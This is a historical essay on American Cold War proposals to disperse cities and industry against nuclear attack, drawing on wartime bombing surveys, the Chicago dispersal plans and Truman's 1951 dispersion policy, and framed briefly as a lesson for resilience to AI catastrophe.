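# Cold War dispersal against nuclear attack and its lessons for resilience to AI catastrophe

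## What dispersal meant, and what the bombing of Germany and Japan had shown

Dispersal, or dispersion, is the practice of spreading out people, factories or offices so that one weapon destroys less of the whole. Armies have long dispersed troops and parked aircraft. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, American scientists, planners and officials proposed dispersing cities. Their proposals raised the question of whether a society can make itself a poor target, and how much that would cost. The question has returned since 2023 in debates over artificial intelligence, because some researchers doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI capabilities from every hostile or careless user, and want to limit the damage such capabilities could do. American dispersal was a similar effort, now finished, with a record of what it cost and how much it moved.

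The proposals differed greatly in scale. General dispersal would have moved whole cities, both industry and population, into smaller and more widely spaced settlements. Selective dispersal applied only to a few critical plants, bases or offices. Like shelters and stockpiles, both are forms of passive defence, which reduces the damage from an attack without stopping it. Active defence intercepts the attack, for example with fighters and anti-aircraft guns. Hardening, a broader term, means changing likely targets or systems in advance so that attacks and accidents do less damage. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. A country can be resilient without much hardening. Its factories may burn easily, but it can recover fast if it has spare machines and workers.

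Much of the expense of dispersal comes from losing what economists call agglomeration, the gain firms and workers get from being close together. A factory in a large city has suppliers nearby and a pool of trained people to hire from. If it moves forty miles out, it needs more freight, time and management to get things that were almost free in the city.

### How far a bomb reaches

How much distance is enough depends on the weapon. Blast spreads through a volume of air, and the volume in which the pressure passes a given level grows roughly in proportion to the energy released, called the yield. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the radius of destruction, R, goes with the cube root of the yield, Y:

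R₂ / R₁ = (Y₂ / Y₁)^(1/3)

Multiplying a bomb's yield by eight doubles the radius of destruction, and multiplying it by a thousand increases the radius tenfold. A one-megaton bomb, which releases as much energy as a million tons of TNT, raises the air pressure by at least 20 pounds per square inch out to about 1.5 miles, enough to destroy multi-storey office buildings of reinforced concrete. A 20-megaton bomb does the same out to about 4.1 miles, less than three times as far. The area destroyed grows as the two-thirds power of the yield, so it also increases more slowly than the yield.

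A planner can use this rule to work out how far apart to place factories. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), a report by the US Strategic Bombing Survey, put the average radius of structural damage to brick buildings at Nagasaki at 6,000 feet. One such bomb, bursting midway between two brick factories, could damage both unless they stood more than 12,000 feet apart, a little over two miles. The gap would have to be about four and a half miles for a bomb eight times as powerful, and nearly twenty-three miles for one a thousand times as powerful.

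These figures cover blast alone. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) report in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* that postwar investigators attributed most of the estimated 200,000 casualties in Japan to burns. American military planners nevertheless left fire out of their damage calculations because it was hard to quantify. Safe distances calculated from blast radii were therefore likely to be too short.

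### German factories under the bombs

The bombing of Germany gave American planners their largest body of evidence on dispersed industry. The Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) on President Roosevelt's directive in November 1944, with positions for about 1,150 civilians, officers and enlisted men. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, collected production records and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders.

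Germany's aircraft industry was the most striking case. Planners had spread it across the country with air attack in mind, but they did little to break up individual plants until 1943. In the second half of that year, Allied bombers dropped 5,092 tons on 14 plants, most of which built airframes (aircraft without their engines). Monthly acceptances of the Me 109, the standard single-engine fighter, fell from 725 in July to 357 in December. The Survey attributed part of the drop to the dispersal that the raids had prompted, and part to bad weather that delayed acceptance flights.

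Germany made dispersal of its aircraft factories compulsory in February 1944, when the heaviest raids began. A "fighter staff" under the armaments ministry split the factories into hundreds of sites, many in forest clearings, as the historian Peter Galison recounts in *War against the Center* (2001). Output rose, and the air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the plants had been attacked.

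That rise is weaker evidence for dispersal than it looks. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) found that the industry had started with at least twice the plant and equipment it was using, since most facilities ran a single shift. Managers had also planned the upswing of spring 1944 six to nine months earlier. The increase was smaller when measured by airframe weight than by number of aircraft. An article in Caltech's Engineering and Science Monthly credited the quick recovery after February to rapid repair of the least damaged plants and to multiple shifts, with extra rations for workers working long hours. *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, by Budraß, Scherner and Streb, uses the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the industry. It traces the boom to decisions of 1937 and 1938, when the government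 replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices and made producers concentrate on a few types of aircraft.

A better test compares what Germany built with what it could have built. The Survey's aircraft analysts estimated that bombing reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when reported production was 53,000. They attributed about half of the loss to direct destruction of airframe plants and the other half to dispersal and inefficient working in the scattered plants. On these figures, dispersal reduced output by roughly 9,000 aircraft, more than a tenth of what Germany could have built. The analysts still thought that an undispersed industry would probably have lost as many aircraft or more. Their judgment implies a modest net gain from dispersal at best, and it depends on an estimate of hypothetical output.

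Scattering also hid the factories. Allied intelligence lost track of many units once they had moved, and official estimates put German production for 1944 at 22,440 aircraft, little more than half the true figure. But every new site added journeys for parts and subassemblies, so the dispersed industry depended more on the railways than the old one had. When bombing wrecked the transport system in the last months of 1944, final assembly points ran short of components. "In the end, dispersal defeated itself," the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded. German planners then tried to concentrate production again, underground, but the effort took millions of man-hours and came too late to affect the war.

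Ball bearings looked like an ideal target because nearly every machine needed them and about half of Germany's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943 some 200 American bombers struck the town, and its September production fell to 35 percent of the pre-raid level. A second large raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers, and another 138 were damaged. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

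The Germans used the pause to protect and disperse the industry. Speer, the armaments minister, put his associate Philip Kessler in charge, and by August 1944 half of the Schweinfurt works had moved elsewhere, according to Galison. Total production was back to its old level by that autumn. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. Dispersal was only one reason. Manufacturers also drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and machine tools proved much harder to destroy than the buildings around them. This passive defence also depended on active defence, because German fighters and guns had given the industry four months in which to move.

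Oil production was harder to disperse. Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel in 13 large synthetic plants, with a few small additions in 1944, and engineers could not easily break up these interconnected works. Edmund Geilenberg, whom the government put in charge of recovery, used up to 350,000 men on repair, dispersal and underground construction, but the programme was still incomplete when the war ended. Synthetic output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks of May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. The difficulty of moving the plants was half the reason. The other half was that the bombers came back each time a plant restarted, which they had not done at Schweinfurt. The largest plant, Leuna, took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times the tonnage the Allies dropped on the bearing industry, and averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first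 attack to the end of the war.

Power stations posed the same difficulty. They stood in a limited number of places, electricity could not be stockpiled, and repairs took a long time. The Survey calculated that losing 45 large stations would have cut Germany's generating capacity by almost 40 percent. The Allies never made power stations a primary target, so the serious consequences the Survey predicted were never tested. Secret German minutes support the prediction, since they record officials' worries that the enemy would discover the weakness. Selective dispersal was therefore easiest for industries made up of many separable machines, and least useful for the large fixed plants on which those industries depended.

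The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the German economy was "resilient under air attack" because it was undermobilized for most of the war. Unused machinery, full warehouses and a large labour supply let managers replace what they lost. An economy already running at full capacity, or one with few stocks, would have had less to fall back on, however widely it had spread its plants.

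Germany also dispersed its industry by means unavailable to a peacetime democracy. The official in charge of bearings could requisition men and materials with unlimited priority. Moving Focke-Wulf's aircraft production into East Prussia and Poland gave the regime new supplies of forced labour, as Galison points out, and the Gestapo at times used terror to raise output. Measuring the harm of dispersal only in lost aircraft leaves out what these workers suffered.

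Above all, German managers had time to move, because conventional bombing came in repeated raids. A firm whose roof was destroyed in August could be in another town by spring. An atomic attack left no such time. The bomb fell on Hiroshima 45 minutes after the all-clear from an earlier alert, and *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* describes the surprise as almost complete. The Survey estimated that it would have taken 210 B-29 bombers with conventional loads to do the damage that one aircraft did there. Dispersal therefore had to be finished before the war began. Each year of peace, a country would have to give up some of the economic gains from concentrating its industry, for protection against an attack that might never come.

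### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the American city

Hiroshima and Nagasaki supplied the only direct evidence on atomic bombs, and the Survey thought it supported dispersal. All the major factories in Hiroshima stood on the edge of the city and escaped serious damage. At Nagasaki, the plants and dockyards at the southern end of the city survived intact, while those in the valley where the bomb exploded were heavily damaged. Hospitals and clinics fared worst, because both cities had crowded them into the centre.

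The finding about factories depends on where the bomb fell. The Hiroshima bomb exploded over the city centre, but an attacker who wanted to destroy the factories could have aimed at them, as the damage in the Nagasaki valley shows. Being at the edge of the city protected a plant from a bomb aimed at something else. That protection was useful because a single bomb could not cover everything, but it would shrink as bombs grew more powerful. By the cube-root rule, a bomb eight times as powerful would have produced the same blast pressure at twice the distance.

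The comparison of deaths needs similar care. Between 35,000 and 40,000 people died or went missing at Nagasaki, about half as many as at Hiroshima, although Nagasaki's population was denser and its bomb more powerful. The *Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* attributes the difference mainly to the gaps between Nagasaki's built-up areas, because much of the explosion fell on hills, water and empty ground. The Survey's figures fit this explanation. Nagasaki had more deaths per square mile destroyed than Hiroshima (20,000 against 15,000), but a much smaller area was destroyed (1.8 square miles against 4.7). The Survey estimated that the Nagasaki bomb would have damaged about five times as much area on a large enough target without hills. However, the hills and open gaps both limited the damage, and a planner can lay out only the gaps.

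The investigators then asked what would have happened if the target had been an American city. They called a "reshaping and partial dispersal of the national centers of activity" drastic and difficult, but an ideal towards which practical steps could lead. Most of the steps they listed were selective and cheap. Government and industry could scatter the plants, headquarters and hospitals they were going to build anyway, and the Survey thought the Veterans' Administration could do so in its current hospital programme at no extra cost. President Truman's 1951 dispersion policy likewise applied to new industry and left existing plants in place. The Survey also recommended reserves of critical materials, spare capacity in key industries and more than a few plants making each essential product, much like the slack that had kept German production going.

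The Survey warned that the country had to start acting on this advice at once or the cost would become prohibitive. It also warned that passive defence could preserve a functioning nation only through an initial or partial attack, and that such measures would be "ineffectual palliatives" against "full and sustained attacks".

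## The first proposals to spread out American cities, 1945–1948

Much larger plans were already in circulation when the Strategic Bombing Survey listed its cheap, selective steps in 1946. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had been one of the first to see that an atomic bomb was possible. On 10 December 1945 he told a Senate committee that the United States would need ten years, at $20 billion a year, to relocate and decentralise its industries and population. He thought the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. He concluded, as Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* (1945), that the United States would be at a disadvantage in an atomic arms race. He suggested that the two countries exchange scientists so that each could check that the other was not using atomic power for military purposes.

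The Soviet figure is hard to believe. A dictatorship could order people and factories to move, as the Soviet government had done during the war, but it would still have had to build the new towns. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, and many of its western cities were in ruins.

### A country of small towns

"Dispersal of Cities and Industries" appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in April 1946. It was written by three of Szilard's Chicago colleagues, the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on the bomb. They proposed to empty every American city of more than 50,000 people and rehouse the inhabitants in new towns along the lines of a nationwide grid, which could bend to suit the terrain. The bookseller Ptak, who summarised the article in 2010, counts 20 million new homes in the plan, besides new sites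 for industry. The three men rejected elaborate underground cities as too expensive. They expected the work to take ten years and cost about $200 billion.

American gross domestic product was about $228 billion in 1946, so the plan would have taken almost 9 percent of national output each year for a decade. That is more than American firms were investing in new plant and equipment, which Truman (1951), in his *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, put at some $18 billion a year in the late 1940s. The United States had devoted more than a third of its output to the war in 1944, so it could have funded the plan, but finding enough builders would have been harder. Building twenty million homes in ten years meant two million a year, about twice as many as in 1925, the best year for homebuilding before the war.

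Klein set out the calculation in a memorandum that survives among Szilard's papers, along with one by the Chicago sociologist Louis Wirth and an unsigned one, *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries*. Klein estimated the cost of replacing buildings in the main metropolitan districts, and factories and utilities wherever they stood. He assumed that firms could take their machinery with them. In 1934 dollars, housing came to $43 billion, private plant to $59 billion and government plant to $30 billion, or $132 billion in all. Consumer prices rose by almost half between 1934 and 1946, which brings the total to about $190 billion, close to the published figure.

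Klein thought Americans could pay for the programme and still consume more than ever. Spread over a decade, it would cost less than a third as much a year as the country had spent on munitions and construction in the peak year of the war. It would also keep people in work at a time when many economists feared a slump. But his own figures make the building work look harder than he allowed. He put construction at about $11 billion in 1942, the record year, and $8 billion in 1929. The programme would have added at least $13 billion a year to normal building. That would have needed a construction industry about twice the size of the wartime one, yet he wrote that the existing industry was large enough.

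Klein also left out some of the main losses from dispersal. He ignored the distress of uprooting communities, arguing that a democratic vote for dispersal would show that most people valued safety more. But a majority can vote for a move that ruins the minority, so such a vote would not by itself justify ignoring that distress. For lost production, he counted only the output plants would lose while moving, which he put at less than $1 billion a year. He did not count the benefits firms get from clustering together, which they would have lost every year after the move.

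Wirth paid more attention to what the government would have to do. In 1940, 29 percent of Americans lived in the country's 92 cities of more than 100,000 people. Wirth calculated that limiting every city to 100,000 people would require 286 new cities, and limiting them to 50,000 would require 703. He estimated that the minimum programme would cost about $15 billion a year for ten years.

Wirth did not expect people to move voluntarily in an orderly way. Emptying the centres would wipe out billions of dollars in property values, because urban land owes its value to its location. Owners would resist, even though no real wealth had disappeared. Each firm's choice of site also depended on where other firms and workers went. Public control would therefore "virtually have to be total", and would have to continue after the move to stop people and industry from concentrating again. Wirth thought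 this would probably require public ownership of urban and industrial land. It would also require either constitutional revision or an indefinite national emergency.

Wirth wanted international control of atomic weapons. He worried that discussing dispersal would give Americans a false sense of security and lead other governments to doubt that Washington thought control essential. But publicising the enormous cost of dispersal might persuade voters that control was the lesser evil. He and Szilard therefore had a motive to make dispersal look expensive. Klein reached a similar sum even though he was arguing that the country could afford it. That gives the estimates some support, although the three men worked at the same university and may have shared their figures.

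### Strips, cells and extra bombs

Planners who wanted to protect cities from the bomb favoured two layouts. A linear or ribbon city is much longer than it is wide, with homes, industry and services along its whole length. A cellular city consists of separate communities with open country between them. Both ideas were older than the bomb. Developers began a linear suburb at Madrid in the 1890s, and the English reformer Ebenezer Howard proposed clusters of small garden cities in 1898.

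In a draft of *The Absolute Weapon*, by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), the Yale strategist Bernard Brodie explained the military reasoning using the example of a city of nine square miles. A strip one mile wide and nine miles long would lose less to a single bomb, however well aimed, than a square three miles on each side. If the bomb destroys everything within 1.5 miles, it destroys about 7.1 square miles when dropped on the centre of the square. Dropped on the middle of the strip, it destroys about 2.9, because most of the blast falls on open land to either side. If the city were split into nine cells of one square mile each, three to five miles apart, a bomb on one cell would destroy only that cell.

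Brodie thought the gain far too small to justify the cost. Three well-spaced bombs would destroy the whole strip, and the attacker could make and deliver the two extra bombs for a tiny fraction of the cost of rebuilding a square city as a strip. Some planners put the cost of their programmes at $300 billion, about a third more than the national output of 1946. Bigger bombs would make the strip even less worthwhile. By the cube-root rule, a bomb 27 times as powerful has three times the reach, so one would destroy almost the entire nine-mile strip. Time's *The New Improved Attack* reported that Teller himself had warned in the Bulletin that future bombs might easily surpass those of the last war.

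Large cities would also have been absurdly long if laid out as ribbons. Brodie estimated that New York would stretch the length of Pennsylvania. An appendix filed with Wirth's memorandum estimated that Chicago would be about 200 miles long and called that impracticable, though it found that a town of 50,000 could fit into a strip one mile wide and five miles long.

An unsigned calculation in the same folder compares layouts more generally. It assumes that buildings stand in long parallel strips a distance d apart, and that the attacker aims at one of the strips. The reach of the bomb, σ, combines the spread of its destruction with the error in aiming. D is the expected damage, divided by the damage the same bomb would do if the same buildings were spread evenly over the whole area:

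D = (d / (σ√(2π))) × (1 + 2e^(−d²/2σ²) + 2e^(−(2d)²/2σ²) + 2e^(−(3d)²/2σ²) + …)

The first factor rises with d because wider spacing crowds more buildings onto each strip. The terms that follow add the damage to the strip under attack and to its neighbours on both sides. With strips 2σ apart, D is 1.01, so the attacker gains almost nothing from the buildings being in strips rather than evenly scattered. At 3σ, D is 1.22. For towns in a square grid the ratio is D², so at 3σ an attack does about 50% more damage than it would to an even scatter.

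Planners therefore did not need to isolate every house. But if the country's average density stayed the same, towns large enough to support industry would have to be far apart, and each would be a more worthwhile target. As weapons improve, σ grows and D moves back towards 1, until the pattern of settlement stops mattering. Only a lower average density would then reduce the loss, and that is hard to achieve because a country cannot easily add land.

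The unsigned memorandum made the same case by comparing costs. Its writer imagined moving the 66 million Americans who lived in towns of 10,000 or more into 6,600 towns of exactly 10,000, each of them a target. A plutonium plant like the one at Hanford, in Washington State, could supply about 50 bombs a year, so twenty such plants, costing about $5 billion, could supply 1,000 bombs a year. On these assumptions, an enemy could destroy even a thoroughly dispersed America within ten to twenty years. The writer thought that a less extreme dispersal, into towns of up to 100,000, would take 25 years and cost $200 billion, not counting land and railways.

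This is an early example of reasoning about the cost exchange, which is how much a defender must spend to offset each extra dollar an attacker spends. The writer made the attacker's task look too easy. The $5 billion covered the plants but not the aircraft and crews, and the writer assumed that every bomb would reach a separate town. The plants would also have needed about 60,000 tons of uranium, three times the known world supply, and the writer trusted prospectors to find more. But dispersal would have cost forty times as much as the plants, so the attacker could have spent several times more than $5 billion and still kept a large advantage. The writer concluded that any promise of escape from atomic war was a delusion that weakened the case for world government.

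### Moving only what a war would need at once

Brodie rejected the redesign of cities but still wanted some dispersal. He expected the United States to be attacked first in any atomic war and to lose its cities within days or weeks. Production on the scale of the Second World War would then be impossible, so the armed forces would have to fight with the men and weapons they already had. He thought passive defence would be most useful for preserving the ability to strike back, because an enemy who expected retaliation would be less likely to attack.

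To that end, he proposed that the government list the industries "especially and immediately necessary to atomic bomb warfare", a small part of the total, and move them out of the cities along with their workers. It would break up the largest plants where it could and leave other industries in place. It would also spread hospitals, water, food, fuel and communications around each city, on the model of a warship's watertight compartments, so that one hit could not disable them all.

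Brodie also wanted the government to put up temporary shelter and store food in the countryside, because people who survived the first bombs would have to leave the cities to stay alive. He called this the dispersal "not of cities but of air-raid shelters". Like the Bombing Survey, he wanted better sites and sturdier designs for construction that was about to happen anyway.

This selective dispersal was much cheaper than the Chicago plan, but Brodie did not estimate its cost or name the industries he would move. Choosing them would have been hard. Few factories would be needed immediately if stockpiles built beforehand decided the war. If factories did matter, the essential ones relied on suppliers that Brodie would have left in the cities. Bombing those suppliers could leave a plant in the countryside short of components, as had happened to Germany's scattered aircraft factories.

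Dispersal also made active defence harder, because fighters and anti-aircraft guns that could be grouped around a concentrated target had to be spread across a scattered one. Brodie knew this but gave it little weight. A partial defence was worthwhile against ordinary bombs, but a single atomic bomber that got through could destroy a city.

### Why planners and architects joined

Planners and architects had been trying to thin out crowded cities for decades, and the bomb gave them another reason. *Defensive dispersal and the nuclear imperative in postwar planning* (Dudley, 2001) describes the bomb as a potent argument for the low-density growth that later critics blamed for sprawl and urban decline. Wirth's memorandum shows how established the other reasons were. He listed 16 common complaints about large cities, including slums, traffic, crime, smoke and time lost travelling to work, and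 put vulnerability in war last.

Ludwig Hilberseimer, a German émigré architect in the United States, had worked on decentralised cities since at least the 1920s and lectured on "Cities and Defense" to Chicago architects from 1941. His book *The New City* appeared in 1944, before the public knew about the atomic bomb. It proposed low-density settlements joined to the surrounding landscape, mainly to reduce traffic, pollution and ill health. Protection from air attack was a secondary benefit (Panigyrakis 2022, *Architects and the Atomic Age*). After Hiroshima, Hilberseimer revised the passage on defence and suggested that military needs might decide whether his ideal was built.

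His associate Alfred Caldwell was more alarmed. Caldwell wrote in the December 1945 Journal of the American Institute of Architects that "atomic bombs and concentrated city centres cannot coexist in the same world". He thought dispersal was probably the only defence if war came.

Tracy Augur, a past president of the American Institute of Planners and a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, did the most to combine the two arguments. He proposed what newspapers called a "cluster city", a group of small cities separated by open country. *"Cluster City" for Atom Age*, an item in a Utah newspaper, described cities of about 60,000 people each, separated by four to five miles. Augur said this layout would make cities safer and more pleasant to live in. In articles published in 1948, he argued that dispersal would also clear slums, make industry more efficient and avoid unrest, and that it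 would pay for itself.

That claim was doubtful, though attractive because it removed the main objection. If leaving the city was profitable, firms already had reason to go, and those that stayed presumably found its suppliers, customers and workers worth the congestion. Wirth sympathised with the complaints about cities but also listed what people would miss, including economic opportunity, personal freedom, and the hospitals, publishers and orchestras that might not survive without a metropolis. By 1953 the architect Josep Lluís Sert was opposing Augur directly at a professional conference, arguing that architects should rebuild city centres and respect the historical pattern of towns.

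The two aims also called for different kinds of building. A planner who wanted gardens and less crowding could be content with suburbs. Galison notes that housing shortages, property prices and racial tension were already pushing Americans towards them. Wirth warned that suburbs were not enough for defence. They touched the central city and one another, so they enlarged the target. He wanted distant satellite towns to replace them and the centre to decline in absolute terms.

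Brodie was willing to encourage suburbs, because fewer people per square mile meant fewer deaths from each bomb. Suburbs would save lives in the first attack, but they would do little to make a city less valuable as a target. They required none of the controls that Wirth thought satellite towns would need.

### The standards of 1948

Meanwhile, Congress ordered the National Security Resources Board, which advised the president on mobilising the economy for war, to explore industrial relocation. Little happened in 1947. In September 1948 the board published *National security factors in industrial location* (1948), a 12-page booklet that the government sold for 15 cents. The board warned that dense groups of plants would attract attack. It recommended limiting industrial concentrations to less than five square miles, or towns to fewer than 50,000 people, and spacing them about ten miles apart.

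These sizes and distances suited the bombs of 1945. Five square miles is close to the 4.7 square miles destroyed at Hiroshima, so an attacker would need roughly one bomb for each concentration. The ten-mile gap left a wide margin, since by the cube-root rule a bomb bursting midway between two brick factories ten miles apart would have to be about 85 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb to damage both.

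The board used the same population limit as the plan by Marschak, Teller and Klein, but it only advised firms on where to build and did not propose emptying existing cities. It had no subsidy for firms that followed the advice and no penalty for those that ignored it. Truman acknowledged three years later that firms were still putting most of their new plant in areas that were already highly industrialised.

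## The fight over factory location in Congress and Truman's order, 1949–1951

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Experts had warned Washington for nearly four years to expect one by about 1950, but according to Galison, officials and scientists still reacted with near panic. The test made the choice of factory sites more important, because a plant built in 1950 would stand for decades while the Soviet Union added to its stock of bombs.

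The test made dispersal more urgent, but the money came only with the Korean War, which began in June 1950. Truman (1951) told Congress on 23 August 1951 that national security spending was about $40 billion a year and that he expected it to pass $60 billion within a year, when it would take a fifth of national output. The armed forces needed more steel, aluminium, engines and aircraft than existing plants could make. The government was about to help pay for many new factories, and members of Congress wanted to know which states would get them.

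It also had new ways to influence where factories were built. Firms that ignored the National Security Resources Board's advice in 1948 had lost nothing by it, but by 1951 officials controlled tax relief, scarce metals, loans and a much larger volume of military contracts. Some of this power came from the Defense Production Act of September 1950, which, according to Brown and Else (2014) in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, gave the president broad powers to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defence. Truman complained in his August message, however, that the government still lacked authority to build defence plants where it needed them. Private firms would therefore own most of the new factories and decide where to put them, unless the government attached conditions to its help.

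### What a certificate of necessity was worth

For many firms, the most valuable help was the certificate of necessity. Congress had used it in 1940 and revived it in the Revenue Act of 1950. Firms normally deducted the cost of a factory from their taxable income gradually over its useful life, but a certificate let them deduct the cost of a defence-related plant in equal parts over five years. Officials could certify all or part of the cost.

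Suppose a plant cost $10 million, had a useful life of 25 years and belonged to a firm that paid tax at 50 percent, close to the federal rate of 1951. Without a certificate the firm would deduct $400,000 a year. With a certificate for the full cost it would deduct $2 million a year for five years, which would cut its tax by an extra $800,000 a year, or $4 million in all. It would then have nothing left to deduct, and would pay $200,000 a year more than otherwise for the next 20 years, which also comes to $4 million. The certificate thus worked like an interest-free loan from the Treasury. Its value to the firm, V, was

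V = t × C × (a₅/5 − a₂₅/25)

where t is the tax rate, C is the certified cost, and aₙ is the present value of one dollar a year for n years. At 5 percent interest a₅ is 4.33 and a₂₅ is 14.09, so V is about $1.5 million, or 15 percent of the cost of the plant. Some firms gained more. A temporary excess profits tax had raised the rate on part of their income to about 80 percent, and a certificate let them take large deductions while that tax lasted.

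The same figures give a rough idea of how far a certificate could move a factory. Spread over 25 years, $1.5 million is worth about $107,000 a year after tax, or $214,000 before tax. A firm would accept a site it did not want in order to get the certificate only if the site raised its yearly expenses by less than about 2 percent of the plant's cost. The certificate might cover the extra freight from a site 15 miles down the railway line, but it might well not cover the added expense of a site in another state, away from suppliers and trained workers.

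By late May 1951 officials had issued 1,570 certificates for investment worth nearly $6 billion, an average of almost $4 million each. Firms had applied for $18 billion, about what American industry had been spending on new plant and equipment each year. These figures come from a 1951 report by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report. If all $6 billion had qualified on the terms in the example above, the Treasury would have put off collecting about $480 million a year in taxes for five years.

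The committee's staff found that the programme was adding to the existing concentration of industry. The subsidy took no account of location, and a House committee found that applicants chose their own sites, which largely explains the result. Extending a steelworks that already had docks, railway sidings and a workforce was usually the fastest way to make more steel, and in 1951 both firms and the government wanted speed.

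This finding weakened the idea that the government could stay neutral between regions by not influencing where factories were built. Taxpayers in every state were helping to pay for factories in the districts that already had the most, which made the country's best targets more valuable.

### The Rains amendment

Albert Rains, a Democrat from the steel and tyre town of Gadsden, Alabama, tried to change this in July 1951, when the House was revising the Defense Production Act. According to TIME, his amendment would have forced new defence plants into less populated inland areas. This went well beyond the 1948 advice, which had only asked firms to leave space between clusters of plants. The amendment would have been compulsory and would have shifted industrial growth from one part of the country to another.

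Factory location was a side issue in a bill mainly about prices. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (1951) shows that on 16 July the House was debating whether the government should be allowed to roll back the prices of farm goods. Production, price, wage, rent and credit controls would all expire at midnight on 31 July unless Congress renewed them.

Southern members had a reasonable military case. An attacker would find little else to hit near a factory outside a small town, while a factory in Detroit or Pittsburgh stood among many other targets. Alabama also had some advantage in distance, since Soviet bombers would have come over the Arctic and Birmingham is about 600 miles further south than Detroit. An inland location gave less protection than it had against enemies who came by sea, because the Great Lakes cities were also inland but lay close to the bombers' northern route.

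They also had an economic motive. The South was the poorest part of the country, and its states had been recruiting factories since the 1930s, when Mississippi began letting towns borrow money to build them. The Second World War had brought the region more than 1,500 new industrial projects, worth nearly $1.6 billion. Many of these plants used newer technology and more machinery than the older southern factories, and they attracted skilled workers. Southern members could expect more such plants if a rule sent the next round of defence plants to thinly populated areas.

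Northern members of Congress feared that the South would take their constituents' jobs in the name of defence. New England had been losing textile mills to southern states for a generation, because wages there were lower and unions weaker. A defence plant in Alabama would remain after the emergency and could then compete with northern factories whose owners and workers had helped pay for it through their taxes. Not everyone in the North objected to southern growth itself. The papers of Gerald Ford, a congressman from Michigan, include a text filed under *America's Town Meeting of the Air*, a radio discussion programme. The speaker sympathised with the South's wish for more industry but wanted national needs to decide where plants went, and called the contest between the regions "at best extremely negative".

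National needs gave reasons both for and against dispersal, so they did not settle the matter. The country wanted weapons quickly, and a rural site might need new roads, power lines and housing before it could produce anything. German aircraft output had risen in 1944 despite dispersal, but the Bombing Survey's analysts still blamed the scattering of plants for part of the industry's shortfall from its potential output. But factories built quickly in the middle of a target might be useless in the war they were built for. The acceptable delay depended on how soon an attack might come, which nobody in Congress knew.

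A coalition from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the Great Lakes defeated the amendment. It would have been hard to pass in the House, where New England, New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the five states from Ohio to Wisconsin held 207 of the 435 seats, only eleven short of a majority. The eleven states of the old Confederacy held 105. A plan that openly moved industrial growth out of the first group needed nearly every vote from the rest of the country, including California and Washington, whose large aircraft factories near the coast might have lost new work under the same rule.

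The northern members were right about the direction industry would move. Between 1954 and 1982, their three regions lost 1.4 million manufacturing jobs, while the country gained nearly three million. Defeating the Rains amendment did not protect northern workers for long, since these losses came without it. The later shift does not show how much industry the amendment would have moved in the 1950s.

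### Three levers

Congress passed the bill on 30 July without Rains's provision, and Truman signed it the next day. On 10 August he issued his own dispersion policy. He said it went further than the advice of 1948 because of the Soviet bomb, the war in Korea, and the probability that a strong air attack could get through any defences. He told the departments to carry out the policy in three ways.

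The first lever covered benefits that firms had to apply for. Officials were, "to the greatest extent practicable", to confine certificates of necessity, critical materials for construction and emergency defence loans to plants that met satisfactory standards of dispersal. Control over materials was probably the strongest part. The government had begun rationing steel, copper and aluminium that summer, and a firm that could not get steel could not build anywhere. But this control would last only as long as the shortages. Certificates could remain useful after the shortages ended, though they were worth little to a firm with no taxable profits.

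The second way to promote dispersal was through federal construction. Agencies were to give "primary consideration" to dispersal when they chose sites for their own facilities. This required no private firm's consent, and the Atomic Energy Commission was already building large plants in rural South Carolina and Kentucky under its own legal powers. Federal construction could do less to disperse ordinary defence production, because the government lacked the authority to build plants for it. Members of Congress introduced three bills to amend the Defense Production Act that September, but none became law.

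The third measure directed the Defense Department to award contracts and plan wartime production so as to make the most use of dispersed factories. This could reward firms that had already moved, but in 1951 few had, and most of the capacity the armed forces needed was still in the old industrial districts.

The effect of these levers also depended on who controlled them. Truman gave the job of setting standards to the Office of Defense Mobilization under Charles E. Wilson, a former president of General Electric, whose main task was to get weapons made fast. Whenever a firm said that a dispersed site would delay production, Wilson and his officials had a strong reason to let it build where it liked, and the words "to the greatest extent practicable" allowed them to.

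Truman's policy named no distance, but TIME reported that all new defence plants would have to be ten to 20 miles from established industrial centres or other key plants, and that firms which did not comply would get no materials, contracts or tax relief. The figure matches the one in *Is Your Plant a Target?*, a booklet that the National Security Resources Board published soon afterwards. Wilson defended the distance to a group of industrialists by saying that a man who had helped to bomb German industry had convinced him it was reasonably safe. The man's experience was with conventional bombs, but the distance was ample against the atomic bombs of 1951.

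### What each limit gave up

Truman limited the policy "mainly" to new and expanding industries. He wrote that existing centres owed part of their efficiency to concentration, and that crippling them might make the remedy "worse than the ill". This limit avoided the main economic objection to the Chicago plan of 1946, which would have given up the benefits of agglomeration all at once. It also meant that the government did not have to pay to move anyone.

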